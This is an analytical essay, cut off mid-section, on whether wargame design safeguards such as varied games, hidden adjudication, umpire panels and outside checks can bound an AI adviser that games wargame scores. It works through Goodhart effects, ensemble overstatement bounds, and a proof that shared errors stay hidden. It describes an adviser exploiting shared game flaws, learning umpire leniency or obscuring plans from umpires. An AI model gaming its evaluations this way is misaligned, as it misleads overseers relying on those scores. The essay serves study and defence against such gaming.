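# Whether exercise design safeguards can bound the gaming of wargames by AI strategic advice

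## Wargames, strategic advice and what it would mean to bound gaming

A wargame is a structured exercise in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict and rules or umpires decide the results. It differs from a military exercise in that no real forces move, and from a computer model that runs without further human input in that the players' choices drive it. Burns's *War Gamers' Handbook*, a guide for the gaming staff of the US Naval War College, adopts the analyst Peter Perla's definition, which stresses that events in the game and the players' decisions affect each other.

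As Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar explain in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (2025), one team in a typical game works out a course of action and writes orders, and an opposing team does the same. Experts then decide what happened, using dice where chance comes in. The teams receive the results and the next turn begins. Designers often decide in advance how many days or weeks each turn covers, so the game stops at a date they have chosen. For most purposes, this fixed end date is harmless.

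Armed forces, government laboratories and think tanks all run wargames. The Naval War College alone handles about forty projects a year. GAO's *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD’s Wargaming Efforts* (2023), an audit for the US Congress, lists the armed services, the regional commands, the Joint Staff, outside research centres and contractors among the American organisations that run or sponsor games. GAO's auditors observed a Navy game about supplying forces under attack, which drew more than 200 participants from over 40 organisations. In Britain, the defence ministry's research laboratory has a dedicated centre, which Dstl's *Defence Wargaming Centre* describes as equipped for manual, computerised and hybrid games. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, an essay from a Washington think tank, estimates that a typical analytical game costs hundreds of thousands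 to millions of dollars.

### Who decides what a move achieves

Adjudication means deciding what each move in a game achieves. The handbook distinguishes three methods. Under rigid adjudication, the result follows from rules, data and procedures that the designers fixed beforehand, as in chess. Under free adjudication, the umpires rely on their professional judgement, as a judge does at an art show. Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rules but lets the lead umpire modify or overrule the results.

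When a convoy in a wargame sails into waters where submarines are waiting, a rigid umpire looks up the number of escorts and submarines in a table, rolls a die and reads off the number of ships lost. A semi-rigid umpire does the same, but might then halve the losses because the convoy sailed in fog. A free umpire, perhaps a former submariner, uses their own judgment and might rule that four ships sank.

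Rigid rules leave less room for the umpire's bias, but they cope badly with moves that the rule writers didn't foresee. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) traces this trade-off to Kriegsspiel, the Prussian ancestor of the modern wargame. Its umpires used tables and dice in the 1820s, but by the 1870s many relied on their own judgement because the tables were too slow. The Naval War College often uses free adjudication today because operational and strategic questions seldom fit a rule set. Free adjudication is less consistent, however. When Epstein had AI judges repeat their own rulings, the rulings changed more often under free adjudication than under semi-rigid adjudication.

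Adjudication can also be open or closed. In closed adjudication, the umpires decide results without the players. In open adjudication, both sides reach the result together in something like a chaired discussion. (The term "closed game" refers instead to a game in which each side knows only what it would realistically know.) The choice matters more than usual when a participant is a system that learns from its results, because open adjudication reveals the reasons for a ruling as well as the ruling itself.

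Such participants already exist. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which put language models through simulated nuclear crises, notes that armed forces already use AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support. In October 2026, Harper's *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* reported plans for US Marines and other service members to play against an AI-controlled adversary. The case of interest here is an AI adviser whose strategic recommendations somebody wants to test before acting on them.

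### Why nobody can mark the advice directly

Strategic advice is harder to score than a weather forecast, which can be checked the next day. A government that follows one plan learns at best how that plan went, and never how the rejected plans would have gone. The result depends on the quality of the plan, but also on luck and the enemy's mistakes. Those would average out over many similar cases, but wars are rare and no two are much alike. If a plan is meant to deter a war and no war comes, it is hard to say whether the plan deserves any credit.

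So wargames stand in for the missing results, but officials told GAO that games are not predictive and that no single game should justify a major decision. Governments most want advice on novel problems for which there is little experience or data, and Downes-Martin (2013) argues in *Adjudication* that the usual methods of adjudication break down on these problems.

Occasionally a war provides a check on earlier wargames. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, said afterwards that players in the Naval War College's games had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. Compton and colleagues quote him in support of simple, human-centred games. But this is one man's recollection, in a lecture at the college that had run the games. It concerns which events the players had imagined, and does not show whether the plan that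 scored best in those games was the best plan.

### Nine games and a blockaded island

In a hypothetical case, a government wants to keep an island supplied through a blockade. An AI adviser draws up K plans, where K, the search size, might be ten or ten thousand. Nine wargames score every plan on a common scale, and the adviser recommends the plan with the highest average. The nine games form an ensemble, a set of judges whose scores are combined. They differ in their maps, loss tables and umpires, and in how the blockading fleet behaves.

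Each score equals the plan's real value plus some error. Some of that error is specific to one game. For example, if the rules of game four make minesweepers more effective than they really are, plans that rely on minesweepers score too high in that game only. Averaging over nine games dilutes this game-specific error. But all nine games also stop at a last turn, and none of them scores what happens next. One of the K plans uses up the island's food, fuel and ammunition exactly when the game ends. Until then the lights stay on, the hospitals work, and the convoys can wait for safe passages because nobody urgently needs them. The plan therefore beats every prudent plan in all nine games, even though the island has nothing a week later. Because all nine games overrate the same plan for the same reason, this is a shared error, and averaging does not reduce it.

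Real blockade games have fixed ends too. CSIS's *Lights Out?* presents 26 wargames of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity, war game warns* (2025), the scenarios covered 20 weeks of game time. The researchers varied the conditions between games, from the severity of the blockade to whether Japan joined the defence. But they were studying the military problem, not choosing the best of thousands of machine-written plans. An analyst who reads a game report will probably notice an empty warehouse in week 20, so the fixed end becomes a problem when plans are selected by score alone.

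### Goodhart's law

The general form of this problem is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A Goodhart effect occurs when a measure loses its link to the real goal because people or machines select options for scoring well on it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this happens, and each has a counterpart on the island.

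*Regressional* Goodhart arises from noise alone. If the score is the real value plus random error, then picking the highest score also picks a large error. Among five hundred convoy plans of roughly equal merit, the top-scoring plan is the one that had lucky dice rolls. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this happens with every inexact measure. The harm depends on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law* finds only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the real values have, so that huge errors are more common than huge merits, then among the top-scoring options a higher score goes with a *lower* real value. Any proof of a limit on the damage must therefore assume something about the tail.

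*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose the designers built their loss table from convoys of ten to forty ships. If a plan sends three hundred at once, the table still returns a number. The plan that empties the stores is also an example. Ordinary plans leave something in reserve, so under them an island that is well fed on the last turn really is in good shape. It takes a hard search to find a plan for which that fails.

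*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone pursues a goal by changing a measure that correlates with it but doesn't cause it. In past games, harbour queues tended to be short when the island survived, because control of the air produced both. A planner who notices the pattern and sends fewer ships will shorten the queues without improving the island's food supply.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party that has its own goals and exploits its knowledge of how the selection works. Even without malice, an adviser might learn over many games that the umpires rule gently on any plan that cites a famous precedent, and so cite one. Manheim and Garrabrant's "cobra effect", named after the story of colonial subjects who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones, begins when the authority itself rewards the metric, as it does when it trains an adviser on game scores. Measurements from weaker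 systems help least with this variant. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied optimization against a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences and used to score another model's outputs. It warned that the regularities it had measured might break down once systems could manipulate their own scoring.

### The safeguards

The remedies at issue are mostly things that game designers already do, or could do without inventing anything:

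- Varied games: score every plan under many different scenarios, rules and opponents.
- Hidden adjudication: keep the scoring rules and the umpires' reasons away from the adviser.
- Randomized rules: draw loss tables, weather and force levels by lot, so that no plan can fit one setting too closely.
- Panels and rotation of umpires: have several umpires rule on the same move, and change them between games.
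- Outside cross-checks: compare the scores with an outside anchor, meaning evidence of a plan's real value whose errors do not come from the games, such as a live exercise or shipping records.

Most of these safeguards have a basis in current practice. Officials told GAO that wargames should run in series and alongside live exercises and modelling. Epstein collects rotation, panels and the comparison of several adjudication techniques from existing handbooks. Variety used to be the expensive safeguard, but the CSIS essay argues that generative AI lets designers produce many scenarios and simulated players for the price of one traditional game. That helps the first safeguard, but the lower price also lets an adviser try out far more plans, so K grows along with the number of games.

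### Three meanings of "bound"

To say that safeguards *bound* gaming is to say more than that they help. A bound is a proven upper limit, together with the assumptions it needs. But a limit on what? Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, supply definitions that carry over well. They study panels of AI judges that score a model's answers. With games in place of judges and plans in place of answers, the average score of a plan *a* is

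R(a) = q(a) + b + e(a)

where q(a) is the plan's real value, b is an offset that is the same for every plan, and e(a) is an error that varies from plan to plan.

One quantity to limit is the overstatement, which is R − q for the winning plan. A limit on *average* overstatement means that if the adviser repeated the whole procedure many times, the winning plan's score would exceed its real value by no more than a stated amount on average. A government needs this limit if it wants to know whether the island will hold out at all.

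Regret differs from overstatement. It is the real value of the best of the K plans minus the real value of the plan that won. Suppose the games score every plan ten points too high but are otherwise accurate. The overstatement is ten, but the regret is zero because the offset b is the same for every plan and the best plan still wins. Now suppose the winner scores 60 and is worth 60, while the best plan is worth 80 but scores only 55. The overstatement is zero, but the government has lost twenty points of real value. For someone who has to choose one of the plans, the limit that matters is the one on regret.

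Afrin and Shihab's proofs of both limits assume that the plans come from a declared source and that large errors are suitably rare among plans from that source. If the adviser adjusts each new plan using earlier scores, the assumption about errors has to hold at every step. That assumption may be reasonable for plans that staff officers would ordinarily write, but an adviser that searches for the plan with the empty stores is no longer drawing from that source.

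A worst-case limit makes no assumption about where the plans come from, so it would hold against any adviser, including one that knows the rules thoroughly and deliberately proposes the worst plan. A trivial limit always exists, because if scores and real values both run from 0 to 100, no plan can be overstated by more than 100. The hard part is getting the limit low enough to be useful.

Few authors have addressed this exact question, and three of the four main positions on it draw on related problems, chiefly the scoring of language models and the theory of artificial agents. The most hopeful position, which builds on results like Afrin and Shihab's, is that enough varied games, together with an outside check on what the games have in common, limit overstatement and regret. The opposing view is that a capable adviser will find whatever error all the games share, so adding games only adds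 support for the same mistake. A third position would restrict how many plans the adviser may try or how far they may stray from the ordinary. Its reason, stated in *Embedded Agency* (2019), is that "optimizing too hard" leaves the range of typical cases. The fourth comes largely from wargaming itself and denies that games can certify advice at all. An essay in War on the Rocks calls it a category error to treat wargaming as an optimization problem, and Matlin (2026), in *Position*, accepts games with language models as stress tests that can expose a bad adviser, but not as proof that an adviser is safe to follow.

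## The case that varied games and combined checks bound gaming

In machine learning, a regularizer is anything that reduces a model's tendency to fit chance patterns in its training data. The hopeful view is that varied games act as a regularizer for plans. If game four makes minesweepers 40 points too useful, a plan built around minesweepers gains 40 points there and nothing in the other eight games, so its average rises by less than five. To gain 40 points on average, it would have to exploit a different quirk in every game, using the same ships. Game two may overrate huge convoys while game six overrates waiting for bad weather, and a fleet can't sail in full strength and also stay in port. Getting food to the island raises the score in all nine games, so with enough games it is the easiest way to a high average.

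The argument needs the quirks to differ, so it leaves plans like the one that empties the stores to the outside check.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Influence Wargaming Handbook* (2023) gives similar advice, though for other reasons, for games about changing what audiences believe and do. It advises designers to use several adjudication techniques and compare the results, because agreement builds confidence and disagreement indicates the range of possible outcomes. It also recommends rotating players and adjudicators between games, and checking assumptions and outputs both within and outside the game. These measures are meant to counter human bias. Influence is hard to measure, so a flawed ruling can produce a false lesson and then a strategic miscalculation, a risk the ministry thinks is rare in conventional wargames. The handbook doesn't consider an AI adviser that searches thousands of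 plans for a weak spot.

For a proof, the position has to borrow from Afrin and Shihab, again with games in place of their AI judges.

### How much error averaging removes

Suppose there are J games and that, for plans from the adviser's usual source, each game's error averages zero and has variance σ², a measure of how widely the errors scatter. Let ρ be the average correlation between two games' errors. It is 0 if one game's error on a plan doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if all the games have the same error on each plan.

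The average error is the sum of the J errors divided by J, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by J². That sum contributes one term of σ² for each game and one term of ρσ² for each of the J(J − 1) ordered pairs of different games. Hence

Var(average error) = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

With nine games and σ = 1, there are 9 variance terms and 72 covariance terms. If the games are independent, the variance of the average is 9/81, or 0.11. If ρ is 0.3, a fairly modest correlation, the covariance terms add 21.6 and the variance more than triples to 30.6/81, or 0.38.

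The effective number of games is the number of independent games that would do as well:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Nine games with a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.6 independent games. Ninety would be equivalent to about 3.2, and no number of games can exceed 1/ρ, or about 3.3.

The games' errors can also be negatively correlated, which is better than independence. If one game makes minesweepers too strong and another makes them too weak, the errors partly cancel. Designers would correct a rule if they knew which way it erred, but often they know only that the true value lies between two others. They can then build one game on each.

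### From a typical plan to the winning plan

The variance formula describes a plan picked at random, but the adviser recommends the plan with the highest score. Afrin and Shihab prove that, with the constant offset b set aside,

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v ln K)

where ln is the natural logarithm and v is the "variance proxy" of the averaged error. For errors that follow a bell curve, v is just the variance derived above. For other errors it can be larger.

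The proof bounds the largest of the K errors, which the winner's error can't exceed. For any λ > 0, the exponential of λ times the largest error is one of K such exponentials, so it is at most their sum. By assumption, each exponential has an expected value of at most exp(λ²v/2), so their sum has an expected value of at most K exp(λ²v/2). Since the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials, taking logarithms and dividing by λ limits the expected largest error to (ln K)/λ + λv/2. Setting λ to √(2 ln K / v) minimizes this bound, giving √(2v ln K).

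The winning plan scored at least as high as the best plan, so its error must exceed the best plan's error by at least the regret, which is the difference in real value between the two. Regret is therefore at most the gap between the largest and smallest of the K errors. The largest error is at most √(2v ln K) in expectation, and the smallest is at least −√(2v ln K), so expected regret is at most 2√(2v ln K).

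With bell-curve errors and σ = 1, the limits on expected overstatement are:

| Games | K = 100 | K = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One game | 3.03 | 5.26 |
| Nine independent games | 1.01 | 1.75 |
| Nine games, ρ = 0.3 | 1.87 | 3.23 |
| Unlimited games, ρ = 0.3 | 1.66 | 2.88 |

The expected overstatement is measured in units of the typical error of a single game. If one game is typically off by ten points on a scale of 100, the expected overstatement with a hundred plans can be as high as 30 points for one game and 10 points for nine independent games.

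Defenders of the position can point out that the limit grows slowly with the number of plans. Ten thousand times as many plans raise it by a factor of only 1.73. But nine games at ρ = 0.3 with a million plans have a higher limit than one game with a hundred plans. The two limits are equal at about 197,000 plans for the nine games, and an AI adviser can write that many plans far more easily than a government can commission eight more games.

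These limits apply to averages, but a government picks its plan once. Afrin and Shihab also give a limit for a single choice, which replaces ln K with ln(K/δ), where δ is the accepted chance of exceeding the limit. For nine games at ρ = 0.3, a hundred plans and a δ of 5 per cent, the limit rises from 1.87 to 2.40.

The limit on regret looks too loose to be much help. In the same case it is 3.73, or 37 points out of 100, and few serious plans for supplying an island differ by that much. Actual regret may be far lower. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and K, with bell-curve errors and at most 32 candidates. Average regret never exceeded 12 per cent of its limit, and average overstatement never exceeded 56 per cent of its limit. These results are encouraging if the assumptions hold, but the simulation built those assumptions in and so did not test them.

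### What the limit assumes

All nine games must be scored on one scale, which someone has to build using plans kept out of the search. Converting the numbers is easy, but it is harder to show that 60 points from a panel of retired admirals mean the same as 60 points from a loss table.

The limit also holds only if large errors are at least as rare as under a bell curve with variance v, so it fails for heavy-tailed errors.

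The K plans need not be independent, so they can be a hundred variants of one convoy plan. The adviser may also learn from earlier scores, but once it notices that game four overrates minesweepers and acts on this, large errors are no longer rare enough for the bound to hold.

Finally, someone has to know v, which depends on the errors, and the scores alone can't show the part of the error that all the games share. A government that sets ρ at 0.3 because its nine games seem quite different is guessing.

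The position therefore needs an outside check as well as many games. With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.3, each game's error can be split into a shared part with variance 0.3 and a game-specific part with variance 0.7. Averaging over nine games cuts the specific part to 0.08 but does not reduce the shared part. Suppose a live exercise shows how fast the island uses up its stores, and the designers' corrections remove half of the shared variance. For a hundred plans, the limit falls from 1.87 to 1.45. Without those corrections, unlimited further games would lower it only to 1.66. One good exercise could therefore lower the limit more than any number of extra games, provided that it finds the shared error.

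### An adviser trained on the scores

Selection can also work through training, where a developer adjusts the adviser until it tends to write plans that score well, instead of asking for K plans and keeping the best. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) analyse this for language models in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. In their analysis, the developer maximizes the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, and a number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

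Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider n reward models drawn independently from a distribution, with all scores within fixed limits. They prove that, as n grows, the real quality of a model trained on the average of the n scores approaches that of a model trained on the mean score of the whole distribution. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many reward models halve it.

For wargames, the distribution is all the games the designers might have built. If the errors cancel across all of them, the adviser ends up as good as one trained on real value under the same penalty. But if the designers share a habit, the mean score contains that habit, and more games bring the adviser closer to exploiting it fully. For example, a hundred games from a tradition that always ends play on a fixed turn would train an adviser to use up all its supplies on that turn. Monteiro Paes and colleagues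 use the same reasoning to explain "herding", an earlier finding that ensembles of reward models keep the mistakes their members share.

The size of the gap also depends on the penalty, λ, through a constant that in the worst case is exp(2M/λ)/λ, where M is the largest possible score. With M = 1, the constant is 7.4 at λ = 1 and 109 at λ = 0.5, so designers might need about 220 times as many games to make up for halving the penalty. This is a worst case, and the paper's experiments don't test the ensemble theorem. Still, variety provides its guarantee with a manageable number of games only while something else keeps the adviser close to its starting point.

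### Mean, median, minimum or a penalty for spread

So far the adviser has been chasing the mean. The designers could combine the nine scores differently, and each method protects against a different kind of failure. Consider four invented plans:

- Steady convoys score 60 in every game.
- The minesweeper plan scores 56 in eight games and 100 in game four.
- Fast blockade runners score 75 in eight games and 20 in game seven, whose rules wrongly sink most of them.
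- The empty-stores plan scores 90 in every game.

| Plan (real value) | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady convoys (60) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Minesweepers (56) | 61 | 56 | 56 | 47 |
| Blockade runners (75) | 69 | 75 | 20 | 52 |
| Empty stores (10) | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Spread here is the standard deviation of the nine scores. Only the mean ranks the first two plans wrongly, because a single broken game is enough to raise it. Epstein cites a proof that one failed judge can bias a mean without limit, and notes that the wargamer Mouat recommends the median for groups of fewer than about twenty. With nine games, four of a plan's scores can be wildly wrong and the median still lies within the range of the other five.

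The minimum score gives a stronger guarantee, since it can't overstate a plan that at least one game scores correctly or too low. This holds however cunning the adviser is and however heavy-tailed the errors are. The drawback is regret, because one game with an unfair rule can eliminate the best plan, as game seven does to the blockade runners. Adding games makes this more likely.

Subtracting the spread is a milder form of the same caution and also rejects the blockade runners. But it relies on disagreement as a warning sign, which is doubtful. Epstein recorded how far a panel of four AI judges disagreed on each of 378 rulings, and the disagreement did not indicate which rulings were fragile. A shared error produces no disagreement, so the empty-stores plan wins under all four methods.

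Afrin and Shihab compared most of these methods on school mathematics, where the right answers are known. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and five AI judges scored them. The plain mean picked a correct answer for 12 problems, the minimum and the spread penalty for 13 each, and the best single judge for 9. These differences could be due to chance. The minimum and the spread penalty did worse than the mean on overstatement. The model had written at least one correct answer for 44 of the problems, so every method missed most of the problems it could have got right. The test was hard, because only about 3 per cent of the model's answers were correct, but it gives no reason to expect much from a cleverer way of combining the same scores.

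### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes 24 runs of a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. Three base runs used the most likely value for every assumption, and the other 21 changed one or more. Two of the base runs ended in a clear Chinese defeat and the third in a stalemate that was turning against China.

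Repeating the game helped at least once. In one run, the Chinese player tried to defend the home coast and invade at the same time, and lost the whole invasion fleet in a single turn. Other Chinese strategies did much better, and the researchers say they would have drawn a badly wrong conclusion if they had seen only that run.

The project varied a good deal:

- when the United States joins the war, if it does
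- whether American aircraft can fly from bases in Japan
- how much warning the American forces have
- how competent the Taiwanese ground forces and the Chinese landing forces are
- whether a common American long-range missile can hit moving ships

Ship defences are the best example of how varied games can limit gaming. Under the base rules, only about 7 per cent of supersonic anti-ship missiles hit their targets. The historical figure for missiles fired at alert, defended ships is 27 per cent, so the researchers added a case in which 25 per cent hit. A plan that depends on surface ships surviving near Taiwan might do well under the base rules but would do worse in that case.

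Other assumptions stayed the same in all 24 runs. China invades and chooses the day, Taiwan resists strongly, China may strike American and Japanese territory, Australia is the only other ally to take part, and cyberattacks are moderately effective. The runs also used the same rule book, apart from small corrections, and the same preset result for China's opening bombardment of Taiwan. Most runs stopped after about three weeks of fighting, although a full campaign would take months. The researchers judged the outcome by whether Taiwan kept its autonomy, without counting losses, so a plan that sacrificed the entire fleet to hold the island would score as well as one that held it and brought the fleet home.

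Cancian and colleagues needed to keep the rules the same from run to run to see how much each assumption mattered. But a designer who wants to stop an adviser from learning the rules needs to vary them. If the shared rules and scoring produced a correlation of 0.3 between the errors in the 24 runs, those runs would provide only about as much information as three independent games.

The 21 varied runs also tested only a tiny fraction of the possible cases. The team identified 25 assumptions that could each take two values, which makes 33.5 million combinations, and most of the runs changed several assumptions at once. An adviser would have many opportunities to find a plan that works in the combinations that were played but fails in the rest.

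A later game on the same subject let the Chinese and American teams use nuclear weapons, which the list of assumptions for the 2023 runs doesn't mention. Fang (2024) reported on 15 runs of this game, an invasion set in 2028, by CSIS and a wargaming laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. At least one team used nuclear weapons in eight of the runs. A plan that risks a nuclear reply can lose points for it only in a game that allows such a reply.

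## The case that a capable adviser exploits what all games share

Adding games can change which flaw an adviser exploits without removing the reward for exploiting one. Averaging scores over nine games removes most of the minesweeper plan's undeserved advantage, but a plan that gains 30 points in every game from a flaw they all share keeps all 30. Variety therefore steers an intensive search towards shared flaws. According to the opposing view, a capable adviser will end up exploiting them.

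The argument comes mostly from outside wargaming. It draws on a proof about AI judges, an economic model and a long dispute about mathematical models in biology.

### Seven features of nearly every game

*Wargame Pathologies* (2004), by Perla, Weuve and colleagues from the research organisation CNA and the Naval War College, examines how professional military games fail. It first breaks a wargame into parts. Designers can vary some of these freely, such as the map, but others are hard to leave out, and at least seven of those give an adviser something to exploit.

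Games run in turns. If a turn covers a week, the blockading player can't react until the week is over. The other player can therefore bring a month's food into one badly defended port on Monday and move it out by Saturday, whereas a real blockader might notice on Tuesday and attack on Wednesday.

Games also have a last turn. The plan that empties the stores exploits this, and so does any plan whose drawbacks come after the game ends. For example, the island could borrow tankers from an ally and promise it a naval base after the war in return.

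Every wargame includes only a limited set of actions. Rule books list what each side can do, and even when players may propose anything, they propose only what occurs to them. If nobody in the nine games can cut the island's undersea power cable, a plan can rely on that cable for all its electricity at no risk in those games.

An umpire has to rule on every move, even when nobody knows how something like an untried decoy would perform, because the next turn depends on the ruling. If umpires tend to settle their doubts with a middling result, a plan made up of untried methods gets a middling result at every step, though in a real war most of those methods might fail completely.

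Victory conditions have to be measurable. If the games count food and electricity in the island's main towns, a plan can score well by stripping the outlying villages of fuel, boats and doctors.

Players in a wargame lose nothing real. Someone who plays the merchant fleet and loses a third of its crews in one turn will probably send the rest in the next. Real crews might refuse to sail, so plans that need crews to keep sailing tend to work better in games than they would in reality.

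Finally, many designers learned the same doctrine. If the designers of all nine games learned that a blockader never fires on hospital ships, a plan that illegally hides ammunition on hospital ships will get the ammunition through in every game.

Some of these features are easier to remove than others. A government can hire designers from another tradition, or count what happens in the villages. But a game needs a last turn to produce a final score, and making the game longer only changes the date on which an adviser seeking the best score should let the stores run out.

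### Why more play cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores of a panel of judges can't reveal an error that all the judges share. With games in place of judges, the argument has five steps:

1. The score of plan *a* in game *j* is r_j(a) = q(a) + b_j + e_j(a), where q(a) is again the plan's real value, and b_j and e_j(a) are that game's own offset and error.
2. Choose any amount h(a). It may differ from plan to plan, but it must average zero over the plans from the adviser's usual source.
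3. Imagine another world in which each plan's real value is q(a) + h(a) and every game's error on it is e_j(a) − h(a).
4. The score in that world is [q(a) + h(a)] + b_j + [e_j(a) − h(a)]. The two h terms cancel, so every plan has the same score in every game as before.
5. The differences between the games' scores are therefore the same too, so the games disagree exactly as much as before.

The condition in step 2 is only a mild restriction. The offset b_j already contains each game's average error, so adding the same amount to every plan's real value would change only the offset.

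For example, suppose the usual source consists of 1,000 equally likely plans, and all nine games score 999 of them correctly. The remaining plan, which empties the stores, scores 90 but is worth 10. Let h be 79.92 for that plan and −0.08 for each of the others, so that h averages zero.

| Plan | Score in all nine games | Real value if the blockade continues | Real value if the blockade ends on the last turn |
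|---|---|---|---|
| Steady convoys | 60 | 60 | 59.92 |
| Empty stores | 90 | 10 | 89.92 |

If the blockading fleet leaves on the day the games stop, an island that has just run out of supplies comes to no harm. The games then overstate every plan's score by a trivial 0.08 points and rank all 1,000 plans correctly. If the fleet stays, the plan ranked highest in the same games ends in disaster. Because the games stop that day, their results are identical in both cases. Running ninety games instead of nine would average out the dice rolls, but it wouldn't show what happens afterward.

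A tenth game that ran ten weeks longer might score the plan much lower. The designers would then know that at least one game was wrong, though they couldn't tell which from the scores alone. The adviser could also look for a plan that empties the stores ten weeks later.

Agreement among the games is no reassurance either. Afrin and Shihab measure disagreement by the average squared distance between each judge's score and the panel's mean. For nine games treated as judges, with σ = 1 and equal offsets, raising the correlation ρ between their errors from 0 to 0.9 lowers disagreement from 0.89 to 0.09 but raises the variance of the averaged error from 0.11 to 0.91. The two quantities always add up to σ², so a government that knew σ² could find the variance of the averaged error by subtraction. But σ² describes how far scores stray from real values, which the government doesn't know.

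### What this means for a bound

Suppose someone calculates from the scores alone that the winning plan's score exceeds its real value by at most 15 points. Some choice of h makes the excess 16 points and leaves every score unchanged, so the same calculation would give the same guarantee, which would now be false. Without an assumption about shared error, the scores therefore give no worst-case bound tighter than the limits of the scale. A winning plan that scores 90 might have a real value of 0, and a plan the adviser rejected might have a real value of 100.

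Afrin and Shihab's limits on average overstatement and regret still hold under this argument, but only because Afrin and Shihab take the variance proxy v as given, and v includes the error shared across games.

It is easy to state an assumption that would give a worst-case bound. Let c(a) be the shared error on plan *a*, and suppose it is never larger than ε in either direction, for any plan. Suppose also that the game-specific errors have averaged out. The winning plan w scored at least as high as the best plan a*, so, leaving out the offset that both scores contain,

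q(w) + c(w) ≥ q(a*) + c(a*)

and therefore

q(a*) − q(w) ≤ c(w) − c(a*) ≤ 2ε

The left-hand side of the last line is the regret, so regret is at most 2ε. If ε is 5, a plan worth 60 and a plan worth 70 can both score 65. The government might then choose the worse plan and lose ten points, which is the most it can lose. This limit doesn't depend on the search size K, so it holds for ten plans or ten billion, even if the adviser knows every rule in every game.

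Finite play can't establish ε because, by the identification argument, the scores don't contain it. Suppose, though, that the designers knew the real value of every plan they tested, and that a thousand randomly chosen plans all had errors below five points. They could then say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 0.3 per cent of plans from that source have errors of five points or more. Among 10,000 candidates, that still allows about 30 such plans, and an adviser that picks the highest score is especially likely to pick one that the games overrate. The designers couldn't test every plan either. If a plan consists of one choice among ten options in each of twenty weeks, there are 10²⁰ possible plans.

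### Why effort moves towards what the games measure

The identification argument shows that a shared error can stay hidden, but not that an adviser would drift towards one. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) gives a reason to expect some drift. It adapts a 1991 model by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, in which workers neglect tasks that their employer finds hard to measure.

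In the model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities. Each quality improves with effort at a diminishing rate, and the evaluation measures only some of them. A number θ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation, rather than the real goal, drives the agent's choices. If a quality's true weight is w, the agent gives it a weight of (1 − θ)w when it is unmeasured, and adds θ times the evaluation's reward for it when it is measured. Since the budget is fixed, the extra effort for measured qualities has to come from the others. Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured qualities never get more effort than in the best allocation, that they get less whenever both the agent's allocation and the best one give every quality some effort, and that the overall result is always worse than the best one.

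The size of the loss depends on the case. Suppose an adviser has 100 units of shipping to divide between food that arrives during the game and reserves for afterwards. Each use is worth the square root of the shipping it gets, and the government values both equally. Game scores count the food at its full value but leave out the reserves. The best split, 50–50, is worth 14.1. At θ = 0.5, the adviser chooses 80–20 and loses 5 per cent of that value. At θ = 0.9, it puts 99 units into food and loses 23 per cent. Even if it kept no reserves, it would lose 29 per cent.

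So the theorem proves distortion, but not unlimited harm. The loss is greater than zero but may be tiny, and with a fixed budget and a fixed set of qualities, it can't exceed what the best allocation would have produced. But the model's agent can only neglect an unmeasured quality, so the model leaves out the danger that an adviser could use up something the island already has, such as its reserves.

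Wang and Huang also argue that evaluation falls behind as an agent gains tools, because pairs of tools can interact in ways that need separate checks. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities that evaluators measure falls towards zero. Wang and Huang write in their abstract that the severity of the problem then increases without bound, but a shrinking share doesn't by itself imply an unlimited loss.

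They argue that one overall score could not solve the problem because a single number controls only one direction of improvement. This seems too quick, since a single score that weighted every quality exactly as the government does would cause no distortion. The proof depends on some quality having no influence on the score. Nine games with different victory conditions should leave fewer such qualities than one game does, so the model gives some support to varied games.

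Wang and Huang's most alarming suggestion is that sufficiently capable agents will work to weaken the evaluation itself. They say they have not proved this conjecture. In a wargame, an adviser might write plans so intricate that the umpires can't follow them.

### Truth and independent lies

Biologists met a similar problem with mathematical models, all of which simplify nature. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, proposed studying the same question with several models that share a biological assumption but make different simplifications. If the models lead to similar results, those results depend relatively little on the details of any one model.

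Levins's own examples show how this can work and how it can fail. Two of his models predicted that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broad range of conditions. Both left out genetics, so Levins examined a third with a simple genetic system, and the result held. In another case, two models predicted that a high rate of increase leads to a smaller average population. Levins traced this shared result to an unintended side effect in both models, where a high rate of increase also made an overgrown population crash faster. In the simpler model, adding some outside predation could reverse the result.

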